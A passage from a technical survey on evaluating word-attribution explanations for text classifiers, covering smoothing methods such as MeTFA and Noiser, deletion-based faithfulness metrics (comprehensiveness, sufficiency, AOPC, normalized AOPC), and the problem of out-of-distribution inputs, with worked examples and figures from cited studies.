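4. For each word, count the copies in which its score exceeds the threshold. If the word's median score were at or below the threshold, each copy would exceed it with a probability of at most one half, as in a coin toss. A count that is too high for coin tosses marks the word as significantly important, and one that is too low marks it as significantly unimportant. The remaining words stay undecided.

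With ten copies and a 5% significance level, a word has to exceed the threshold in at least nine, because the chance of nine or more heads in ten fair coin tosses is 1.1%, while the chance of eight or more is 5.5%. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. This is an advantage over methods that use the mean and standard deviation, which are reliable only with many copies.

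Gan and colleagues do not correct for testing many words at once. In a text of 60 words whose medians all lie exactly at the threshold, a test with ten copies would by chance mark an average of 0.6 words as important and 0.6 as unimportant. Gan and colleagues reject the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, because images have tens of thousands of pixels. The correction is practical for text, because in a 60-word text eleven copies are enough for a word to pass the corrected test if it exceeds the threshold in all of them.

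MeTFA also produces smoothed scores. It sorts each word's N scores, drops the extremes, and averages the rest. With ten copies, the published formula keeps the second to the eighth smallest. As N grows, the result approaches the median, which is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores. But those few scores may be the ones that show a word matters. For example, the redundant praising words have a slope of 0 in 76% of copies at noise 1, so their median is 0. MeTFA would give them about 0.10 with ten copies and less with more, whereas the ordinary average is 0.24.

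Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA on text with LEMNA, an explainer for recurrent networks that, like LIME, learns from altered copies of the text. They used a bidirectional LSTM that detected toxic comments with 97.5% accuracy, and 100 toxic comments of 40 to 80 words. They replaced words with synonyms at random and measured the standard deviation of each word's score. This deviation averaged 0.153 for LEMNA alone, 0.067 after ordinary averaging and 0.055 with MeTFA, so most of the improvement came from averaging. Averaging ten independent scores would cut the standard deviation by a factor of √10, from 0.153 to 0.048.

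They also report that MeTFA's word rankings were more faithful than LEMNA's. Removing the top words lowered the toxicity score further with MeTFA's ranking, and keeping only the top words preserved more of the score. The results on movie reviews were similar. This is the most direct evidence here that averaging can improve both the stability and the faithfulness of a word ranking. However, MeTFA used ten runs and LEMNA only one, and LEMNA might also have improved with ten times as many samples. The comparison also doesn't show whether the median gives more faithful rankings than an ordinary average.

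On images, MeTFA had mixed results. By standard deletion and insertion measures, it slightly lowered the faithfulness of two explainers, RISE (from 0.401 to 0.374) and ScoreCAM (from 0.466 to 0.433), and raised that of a third, IGOS (from 0.236 to 0.277). When the measurements were repeated on noisy images, MeTFA did better for all three, but partly because it averages over similar noise. ScoreCAM was already stable and gained very little stability from MeTFA. When the brightness of the images varied, one setting of MeTFA made ScoreCAM less stable, raising the standard deviation of its scores from 0.011 to 0.017.

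Gan and colleagues acknowledge that MeTFA cannot fix an explainer with a deeper fault, such as giving every input the same score. Averaging in general also has this limit because it reduces only random error, so a wrong score can still have a narrow confidence interval.

### Noise as a removal rule

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, use noise in a different way. Their method does not smooth another explainer's scores. It is a kind of leave-one-out that blurs each token instead of deleting it, with enough noise to matter but not enough to change the prediction:

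1. Draw a random noise vector of the same length as an embedding.
2. For each token, search for the largest multiple of this vector that can be added to the token's embedding without changing the model's prediction.
3. Take the smallest of these multiples, so that the same amount of noise is safe for every token.
4. Add that amount to one token at a time. The token's score is the fall in the probability of the original prediction.
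5. Repeat with ten noise vectors and average.

The method is meant to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates. Its search takes ten steps per token, so with ten noise vectors it needs about 110 model calls per token, or 2,200 for a 20-token text.

The choice of target score matters more than usual here because the noise can push an embedding in any direction. In the film classifier, moving "not" down by 1 lowers the logit by 3, and moving it up by 1 raises it by 3. These effects cancel, as they do for the other words, so every word gets 0. They do not cancel when the target score is the probability, because it starts at 0.95 and has little room to rise. Averaging over the two directions then gives 0.20 for "not" and 0.09 each for "superb" and "bad". A word's result therefore depends on the curvature of the target score as well as on how strongly the model uses the word.

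Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six language models that predict the next word, with prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", but did not test it on text classification. Their faithfulness score comes from randomly masking parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its attribution score, then comparing the result with that of a random ranking. On prompts about known facts, Noiser averaged 1.81, and the best of nine other explainers averaged 0.59. On biographies, Noiser averaged 5.58 and leave-one-out averaged 3.67. These margins are large, but the measure uses the sizes of the scores, so two explainers with the same word ranking can get different results. Partially masking embeddings is also more similar to what Noiser does than deleting words is.

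A comparison of noise sizes casts some doubt on the explanation for the gain. Ordinary noise with no bound scored 1.09, still well above the best of the other explainers, so the bound cannot explain that part of the advantage. Dividing the noise vector by its expected length, which needs no search, scored 1.72 on average and beat the full method on two of the six models.

A second test gave a larger language model only the top-ranked half of the words and measured how often it could recover the original prediction. It did so for 51% of the prompts when leave-one-out ranked the words and 45% when Noiser did. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues call this a test of plausibility, since it depends on what another model can infer from the words. The results suggest that Noiser's advantage on the masking measure does not carry over to every use of the ranking.

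### Training a classifier with flatter gradients

Instead of smoothing the scores afterwards, a developer can train the classifier so that its gradients vary less. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, do this with a training method called REGEX, which adds three terms to the usual training loss:

- a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the embeddings;
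- a penalty on how much the output can change when the worst possible small change is made to the embeddings, known as virtual adversarial training;
- a term that pulls the model's attention towards its own integrated-gradients scores, both on the full text and on a copy with the lowest-scoring words masked.

Training takes about 2.1 times as long as before, but the finished classifier takes no longer to run. Li and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the target score falls after removing the top words. They rescaled this fall and averaged it over five list lengths, and a higher value is better. The table shows results for classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of movie review, either single sentences (SST) or longer texts (IMDB).

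| Explainer | SST, ordinary | SST, REGEX | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The random ranking serves as a control. If REGEX had simply made the classifier more fragile, removing random words would also have hurt it much more, but it did not. The gain also held on a new kind of text. For a classifier trained on SST and tested on IMDB, REGEX raised the figure for integrated gradients from 0.28 to 0.58.

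However, the comparison is between two classifiers, because REGEX replaces the original with one whose decisions are easier to explain by these methods. It does not provide a more faithful account of a classifier already in use. The figures also combine the effects of flatter gradients and the attention term, so they don't show how much flattening alone contributes. Part of the improvement for attention comes directly from training attention to match integrated gradients.

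Deletion is a fairer test of a smoothing method than the consistency tests Ding and Koehn proposed in 2021, which check whether explanations stay consistent between similar models. A method that makes gradients uniformly flat could do well on a consistency test while losing information about which words matter.

Yeh and colleagues tried a related approach on digit images, training a network to withstand small adversarial changes. This lowered the infidelity of gradient times input from 2.42 to 0.36, while smoothing on the ordinary network lowered it only to 1.88. But infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so it tends to be lower for a network that responds less to alterations, whatever the explainer. The infidelity of the other explainers fell by similar factors, including SHAP's, which went from 1.20 to 0.14. Much of the fall therefore probably came from the network's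 weaker response and not from better scores.

Flat gradients can also hide words that the classifier relies on. The two redundant praising words already have slopes of 0, so a penalty on slopes has nothing to correct there. A training penalty that pushes a network towards such saturation would make its gradient scores steadier but less informative. After flattening a classifier, removing the top-ranked words in groups is a useful way to check that the classifier still depends on them.

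## Testing faithfulness by deleting or keeping the top words

A word ranking can be stable and easy to read but still misdescribe the classifier, so testing its faithfulness requires running the classifier. The usual tests remove either the top-ranked words or all the others. If the classifier relies on the top-ranked words, its score should fall a lot when they are removed but just a little when the other words are removed.

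### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two tests got their usual names from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. For one text x and one word ranking, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on x and record the target score f(x), which in the benchmark is the probability of the predicted class.
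2. Take the top-k words of the ranking.
3. Delete those words, run the classifier again, and compute comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k).
4. Go back to the full text, delete everything except those words, run the classifier, and compute sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k alone).

Higher scores are better for comprehensiveness, and lower scores are better for sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so it helps to check which convention a table uses. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the classifier became more confident without the words that supposedly drove its decision. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of words that people marked in each dataset.

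On the film review, the two tests favor different lists from the earlier sections. Leave-one-out ranks "not" first, and Shapley values rank "superb" first. Deleting "not" lowers the raw score from 3 to 0, while deleting "superb" lowers it only to 1, so leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "superb" lowers the score from 3 to 2, while keeping only "not" lowers it to −1. A smaller drop is better for sufficiency, so Shapley values do better on that test. Using the probability instead of the raw score gives the same results, with drops of 0.45 for "not" and 0.22 for "superb" on comprehensiveness, and 0.68 for "not" and 0.07 for "superb" on sufficiency.

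### Averaging over list lengths

A single k is an arbitrary choice, and the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids it by averaging over several:

AOPC = (1/K) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the top k) ], for k = 1 to K

Sufficiency can be averaged in the same way. The table ranks only the three scoring words of the film review, and the neutral words stay in place when comprehensiveness is calculated. Leave-one-out appears twice because "superb" and "bad" tie for second place.

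| Order of removal | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | AOPC, k = 1 to 3 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: "superb", "not", "bad" | 2 | 3.33 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out: "not", "superb", "bad" | 3 | 3.67 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out: "not", "bad", "superb" | 3 | 2.33 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Random order, on average | 2.33 | 2.89 | 3.33 | 1.89 |

The tie matters so much because of the negation. Once "not" is deleted, "bad" lowers the score, so deleting it next raises the score from 0 to 2, whereas deleting "superb" next lowers it to −2. Leave-one-out gave the two words equal importance because it deleted each one from the full text, where "not" was still present. An AOPC figure for a list with ties therefore needs a stated tie-breaking rule or an average over the possible orders.

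DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, because the average text length in their datasets ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Their formula also counts k = 0. For comprehensiveness, no tokens have been deleted at that point, so it adds a zero to the average and makes every figure a sixth lower than a plain average of the five. In a 16-token text, both 1% and 5% are less than one token, so the result also depends on how the software rounds. These details don't matter when one team runs all the explainers with the same code, but they make figures from different papers hard to compare.

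### The random-ranking control

A fall of 2.33 is smaller than the fall a random order produces. Random rankings show how far the score falls from removing arbitrary words, and an AOPC figure is close to meaningless without that control. The control has to use the same texts, list lengths and removal rule as the real rankings. In the film review, shuffling all ten words instead of the three scoring ones would lower the random AOPC from 2.89 to 1.28, because most of the words removed would then be neutral.

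Leave-one-out scores measure exactly what each deletion does, but the top-ranked word can still do worse than a random one on sufficiency. Keeping only "not" lowers the review's score by 4 points, while keeping one word picked at random from all ten lowers it by 3.1 on average.

For their control, DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over ten random rankings. The table gives their AOPC results for three datasets: film reviews, claims to check against a source (FEVER), and sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other (e-SNLI). The classifier combined BERT with an LSTM.

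| Ranking | Reviews, compr. | Reviews, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention was indistinguishable from a random ranking on FEVER, and worse than random at picking words to keep on e-SNLI. LIME had the best figures on both measures in six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of medical articles, where the classifier did poorly and the gradient had the best figures on both measures. Attention often matched the passages that people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on the film reviews, where higher is better), so its rankings were more plausible even though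 they were less faithful.

### Normalized AOPC

Researchers also use AOPC to claim that one classifier is easier to explain than another. This is harder than comparing two explainers on one classifier, and the raw scores can mislead badly. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why using two linear models, each with four inputs. Both models output 1 for the text in question. The first model's inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's contribute 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. These contributions are the true attribution scores, so a ranking based on them is perfectly faithful. Yet the AOPC for comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because removing the second model's dominant input immediately lowers its output by 0.7.

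The best achievable comprehensiveness also depends on how inputs interact. If either of two inputs is sufficient, as in the redundancy example, removing one has no effect, so even the best removal order lowers the model's output slowly at first. If the model needs both, removing one is enough to lower its output. Edin and colleagues built one model of each kind, both with two pairs of inputs weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The best possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 when either input in a pair was sufficient and 0.925 when both were needed.

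Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could reach for that model and text, and to report where the list falls between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the film review, the six orders of the three scoring words give AOPC values between 2 and 3.67. Rescaled so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, the Shapley list gets (3.33 − 2)/1.67 = 0.8. Leave-one-out gets 1.0 with the lucky tie-break and 0.2 with the unlucky one, and random order averages 0.53. Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked words first. For the Shapley list, that order is "bad", "not", "superb", which has the lowest AOPC, so no ranking could score better on sufficiency.

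Edin and colleagues describe finding the exact limits as trying all N! orders of N words, which for 12 words is 479 million. But deleting words in those orders produces only 2¹² = 4,096 different texts, so one can run the classifier once on each text and build up the best and worst orders from the stored results. For longer texts they use a beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most promising partial orders one word at a time. A beam of five was wide enough for most of their datasets, and the search then took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on one A100 graphics processor. One set of news articles needed a beam of 1,000, possibly because the classifiers' outputs there changed only when several words were deleted together.

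They applied this to twelve publicly available classifiers and eight explainers on five datasets. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The next table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means the order did not change.

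| Dataset | Order of classifiers, compr. | Same, suff. | Order of explainers, compr. | Same, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the ranking of classifiers far more than the ranking of explainers, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The formula partly explains this. For a single classifier and text, normalization subtracts one constant and divides by another, which cannot change the order of the explainers. Their order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

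Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that had compared classifiers by AOPC. One is the paper on REGEX, the training method that flattens a classifier's gradients. We can't tell from that paper's random-ranking control whether the upper limit rose too. If it did, part of the large gain in comprehensiveness comes from the new classifier rather than from more accurate word lists.

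With the best of the eight explainers, normalized comprehensiveness on Yelp was 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier (a close relative of BERT), both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that current explainers do not capture, but they did not test this. Even a score of 1 means only that no other order would do better on this deletion test. For example, leave-one-out got a perfect score on the film review because of the lucky tie-break, which did not make its list any more accurate.

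Researchers still compare classifiers by raw figures. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained classifiers on human-rights judgments with and without a penalty meant to discourage stereotypes. They ranked words with KernelSHAP and kept only the top 5% of tokens, replacing the rest with mask tokens. The average change in probability was 0.128 for the ordinary classifiers and 0.170 for the penalised ones, and the penalised classifiers had the larger change in all five training runs. They conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful.

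The penalised classifiers may instead react more strongly to a text that consists almost entirely of masks. Keeping 10% of the words instead of 1% left the ordinary figure at about 0.13 and raised the penalised one from 0.160 to 0.180. If the lists had identified the words behind the decisions, keeping more of them should have improved both figures. KernelSHAP also had only 128 altered copies, too few to estimate up to 512 scores reliably. Integrated gradients, which does not have that sampling problem, also gave the penalised classifiers a higher figure (0.195 against 0.126 at 5%), but a stronger reaction to masks could explain that too. Testing random rankings on both sets of classifiers would help to separate the two explanations.

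In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on three datasets and on 27 versions of those datasets rewritten to protect privacy. They usually found a trade-off between privacy and the quality of explanations, though the two were compatible in some combinations. Each rewritten dataset produces a different classifier, so any deletion score in such a comparison should be reported alongside that classifier's own limits.

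### Masking words in proportion to their scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the membership of the top k. If two explainers pick the same two words but disagree about which is more important, both get the same result at k = 2. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore replace deletion with partial masking. A word with an attribution score aᵢ between 0 and 1 has its embedding xᵢ changed to

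x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where each entry of eᵢ is randomly 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For soft sufficiency, an entry survives with probability aᵢ, so important words stay mostly intact. For soft comprehensiveness it survives with probability 1 − aᵢ, so important words suffer most. The whole text takes part, and nobody has to choose k. The hope is also that half-masked words are less unfamiliar to the classifier than missing ones.

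Zhao and Aletras divide the resulting fall in probability by the fall from setting the entire input to zero. This differs from NAOPC's normalization because an empty text doesn't necessarily produce the largest fall. Emptying the film review lowers its probability by 0.45, but ordinary deletion of "superb" and "not" lowers it by 0.83, so the normalized value would be 1.84.

The weak point of soft masking is how it turns attribution scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The Shapley scores for "superb", "not" and "bad" are 2, 1 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores are 2, 3 and 2. One could divide each list by its largest score or by its total. The toy formula has one number per word, so masking either keeps or removes the whole word. The average drops in the raw score are as follows.

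| Scaling | Soft comprehensiveness, Shapley | Same, leave-one-out | Soft sufficiency, Shapley | Same, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score becomes 1 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Scores sum to 1 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.94 |

When scores are scaled so that the largest is 1, leave-one-out does better on sufficiency (lower is better) and Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness, the reverse of both results at k = 1. When scores are scaled to sum to 1, Shapley values do better on both. The results differ because the scalings change how much text is kept. Under the first, the leave-one-out scores add up to 2.33, so the sufficiency test keeps an average of 2.33 words, against 1.5 for the Shapley list. Under the second, both lists keep one word on average. Some measures for prompted language models avoid this problem by holding the amount of retained information equal. Negative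 scores also need a rule, since probabilities can't be negative. Noiser had its large advantage on a soft measure of this kind.

### Testing the tests

Once there were several measures, researchers began to compare the measures themselves. Zhao and Aletras cite a 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues as finding that no single explainer is consistently the most faithful. If the ranking of explainers changes with the task, it matters more whether the measure used to rank them is reliable.

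Chan, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a criterion called diagnosticity, the probability that a faithfulness measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they pair an explainer's output with random scores for the same text and assume that the explainer's output is more faithful. If that assumption fails for less than a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. According to Zhao and Aletras, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were more diagnostic than the other measures Chan and colleagues tried, which helped make them the standard choice.

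Zhao and Aletras then used diagnosticity to test their soft versions on four datasets with five explainers.

| Measure | Ordinary deletion | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft masking did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but even its best score was barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Ordinary comprehensiveness appeared to rate random scores higher than a real explainer's about 60% of the time. Some of these cases may be ties, because the formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, and a tie does not count in the explainer's favor. But averaging over five list lengths should make exact ties fairly rare. The advantage of soft masking is also hard to interpret unless the random scores mask about as much text as the real ones.

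The measures also ranked the explainers differently. DeepLIFT had the highest diagnosticity of the five explainers under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372). Zhao and Aletras interpret this to mean that which explainer ranks as most faithful depends on the measure.

A measure can have high diagnosticity without measuring faithfulness, because it only has to prefer an explainer's scores to random ones. Suppose a measure gives a list one point for every content word in its top five and never runs the classifier. Explainers for sentiment usually rank words like "superb" above "the", so this measure's diagnosticity would be well above chance, although it contains no information about faithfulness. A good measure needs high diagnosticity, but high diagnosticity does not show that a measure is good or that it can tell two competent explainers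 apart. A more demanding test needs pairs in which the better explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such pairs by editing what a language model has stored, but it applies them to explanations written in sentences, not to word rankings.

### When the measures contradict each other

Comparing metrics by diagnosticity assumes that they all measure the same thing, some better than others. Shanklin and colleagues dispute this. They prove that infidelity (the error when attribution scores predict the effect of altering the input), sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results to one another for the same decision. Their example has four inputs, A to D, and a score of 20. Removing A, B, C or D alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity uses those single removals, and the other two metrics use the top two inputs.

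| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different list scores best on each measure. The first list perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single word. But C and D can each largely make up for the loss of the other, so removing one has little effect, while removing both takes away 19 of the 20 points. The last list therefore scores best on comprehensiveness.

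An invented example shows only that reversals are possible, but the results from DeYoung and colleagues suggest that they happen often. The gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, while attention scores better on sufficiency in five of them. Some of these margins are only about 0.01, so a few of the reversals could be noise. LIME was usually best on both measures, so contradictions seem more likely when explainers are of similar quality.

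A single measure can also rank two methods differently when its settings change. In the film review, removing one word at a time gives leave-one-out an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values an infidelity of 2.67. Removing two words at a time raises leave-one-out to 5.33 and leaves Shapley values at 2.67. Leave-one-out predicts that removing "not" and "bad" together will lower the score by 5 points, but the actual drop is 1.

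Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. They rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. All eight check a claim against the classifier's outputs, but each defines the three parts differently and so tests a different claim. Requiring a list to be faithful doesn't specify which claim it makes, so they conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

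This is persuasive for word rankings, because different uses call for different tests. Sufficiency matters most to a moderator who sees only the top five words of a long complaint and has to judge whether the classifier had adequate grounds to flag it, because it tests whether those five words alone would have produced the same decision. A developer who plans to strip a suspicious word from all incoming texts needs comprehensiveness instead.

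The appeal to an explanation's use gives less guidance in harder cases, such as credit denials. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in denial notices by Shapley values, calculated against a reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice has to explain why the bank did not approve the application. One method in the official guidance likewise compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But Shanklin and colleagues see arguments on both sides about how to treat factors that act jointly, and they leave that question open. Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ in the film review because of such joint effects, so the most important choice is still undecided here.

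A developer who has already computed three measures can also pick the one with the best result and then think of a use that suits it. Developers can guard against this by writing down the claim, the measure, k and the removal rule before running the test, and by reporting the other measures too. Even a well-chosen claim doesn't help if the classifier's outputs on altered texts are unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, and their framework excludes tests that retrain the model.

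### Do deletion tests favour explainers that delete?

Edin and colleagues report another criticism of these measures, which they attribute to Zhou and Shah and to Ju and colleagues. A deletion measure is itself a way of scoring words, so a good result may show only that the explainer scores words in a similar way.

The charge is true in one case. Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal lowers the target score most, and comprehensiveness at k = 1 measures that drop. With the same target score and removal rule, no explainer can beat leave-one-out on this measure, on any classifier. Its 3 to 2 win on the film review was therefore guaranteed and doesn't show whether it found the right word in some broader sense. The search for the upper limit in NAOPC goes further, because it produces a word ranking chosen only to maximise the measure.

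For longer lists, the evidence that these tests favor explainers that remove words in a similar way is mixed. LIME's strong results in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison are consistent with such a bias, since LIME learns from texts with missing words and the two other methods compared do not. The clearest support comes from Pham and colleagues' comparison of leave-one-out with input marginalization, in which the explainer that used the same removal rule as the test scored better each time.

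However, explainers that delete nothing have beaten those that do. You and colleagues found that two forms of relevance propagation had about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out on long film reviews. Edin and colleagues used the mask token both in their test and in LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out, which should have given all three an advantage. Yet DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the layers of the network without removing anything, did best in the comparison for which they report figures. Using the same removal rule as the test helps an explainer, but it does not determine which explainer scores best once the test removes many words together. Scores based on single deletions can miss the effect of deleting several words at once, as the unlucky tie-break in the film review showed.

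Deletion tests favor explainers that rank words by deleting them, but how much this matters depends on the claim. If a list is supposed to show which words the score would fall without, an explainer that measures those falls directly deserves its advantage. The same result does not prove faithfulness in general, though. An easy check is to repeat the test with a second removal rule, such as masking instead of deletion. An explainer that leads under only one rule has probably matched the test, while leading under both is stronger evidence that it has found words the classifier uses.

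## Why deleted text can mislead the test, and tests that retrain the model

Deleting or masking words can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and a neural network's score for such a text may depend little on the evidence in it. When the score falls, the cause may be the loss of a word that mattered or only the strangeness of the altered text. Repeating a test under both rules doesn't remove this weakness, because both rules share it.

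Suppose two networks, A and B, start from different random seeds and learn the film formula from complete sentences only. Both always give the formula's score on complete sentences. On incomplete sentences, A's score happens to be 4 points too low and B's 4 points too high. Deleting "not" from the film review leaves a complete sentence, but deleting "superb" or "film" does not.

| Word deleted | Fall under the formula | Fall for network A | Fall for network B |
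|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "superb" | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| "film" | 0 | 4 | −4 |

On network A, a list that ranks "film" first scores higher on comprehensiveness at k = 1 than one that ranks "not" first, although "film" doesn't indicate whether the review is favourable. On network B, a list that ranks "superb" first scores below zero, although that word is the strongest praise in the text. Sufficiency is even more prone to this problem, because keeping only a few words nearly always leaves a broken sentence.

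In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) report a sentiment classifier that gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 0.991 probability of being positive. They deleted words in order of their integrated-gradients scores, and the probability fell to 0.880 for "The and words", then rose to 0.946 for "words" alone. Comprehensiveness after five deletions is therefore only 0.045, whatever order those five words are deleted in. It is unclear what probability a classifier should give the single word "words".

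### Is the strangeness part of the model?

Hooker and colleagues, who worked on images, objected in 2019 that a tester cannot tell whether a model did worse because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think a stronger argument is needed. They point out that, for one trained network, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. For example, removing "film" does lower Network A's score for the review by 4 points.

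Their own objection is that people who see a word ranking assume it reflects what the network learned from its data, but the data don't determine how the network scores an unfamiliar text. That score depends heavily on the random seed, the starting weights and the training settings. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a bare mask token, which never occurred in that training. If one training run gives the mask a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.95 gets an importance of 0.45 from the first network and 0.05 from the second, though both learned the same thing about the word.

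This seems right for most uses of a ranking. But a developer who plans to remove a word from incoming texts needs to know how the network reacts to texts without it, even if those texts look strange.

### Training on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues first looked for the removal rule that lowers accuracy the least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten seeds each on SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film reviews, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so differences in accuracy came from the rule. The two best rules were to replace the removed tokens with the mask token and to hide them from the attention layers, so that no other token takes information from them. On SST-2, zeroing the embeddings left BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate than masking did, and deletion left RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate than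 hiding did.

Averaging over a language model's substitutes often scored more than 10 points below the best rule, but the comparison was unfair to it. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals per text for the other rules, but used only one removal for substitution because it was so slow, according to their paper's supplement.

Their remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps as well as complete ones. They add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal rules they retested. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and by at most 1.5.

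The explanation measures changed much more. The next table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points of probability, for BERT classifiers with and without the extra training. It compares LIME with a search that tries about 1,000 sets of words for each list length and keeps the set that scores best on that measure. BoolQ and MultiRC contain questions about passages, and Evidence Inference contains reports of clinical trials.

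| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | LIME, trained with gaps | Search, ordinary | Search, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

LIME lost between 7 and 16 points on every dataset, but the search lost about as much. On average, LIME reached 89% of the search's figure on the ordinary classifiers and 90% on the others. By that standard, its lists were about equally good in both cases, and the drop came from a change in how far any list could push the score rather than from a loss of faithfulness. Hase and colleagues similarly explain that when texts with gaps are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find a set of words that sends its confidence to 0 or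 1.

The ordinary classifiers behaved oddly on SNLI. Choosing the best of about 1,000 random sets of words gave an average sufficiency score of −1.5 points, so the classifiers were slightly more confident on fragments of the text than on the whole text. With the extra training, the average was 15.4. The ranking of explainers also changed. Anchors scored better than LIME on the ordinary classifiers (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME scored better on those with the extra training (27.1 against 31.0).

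### Comparable classifiers with very different scores

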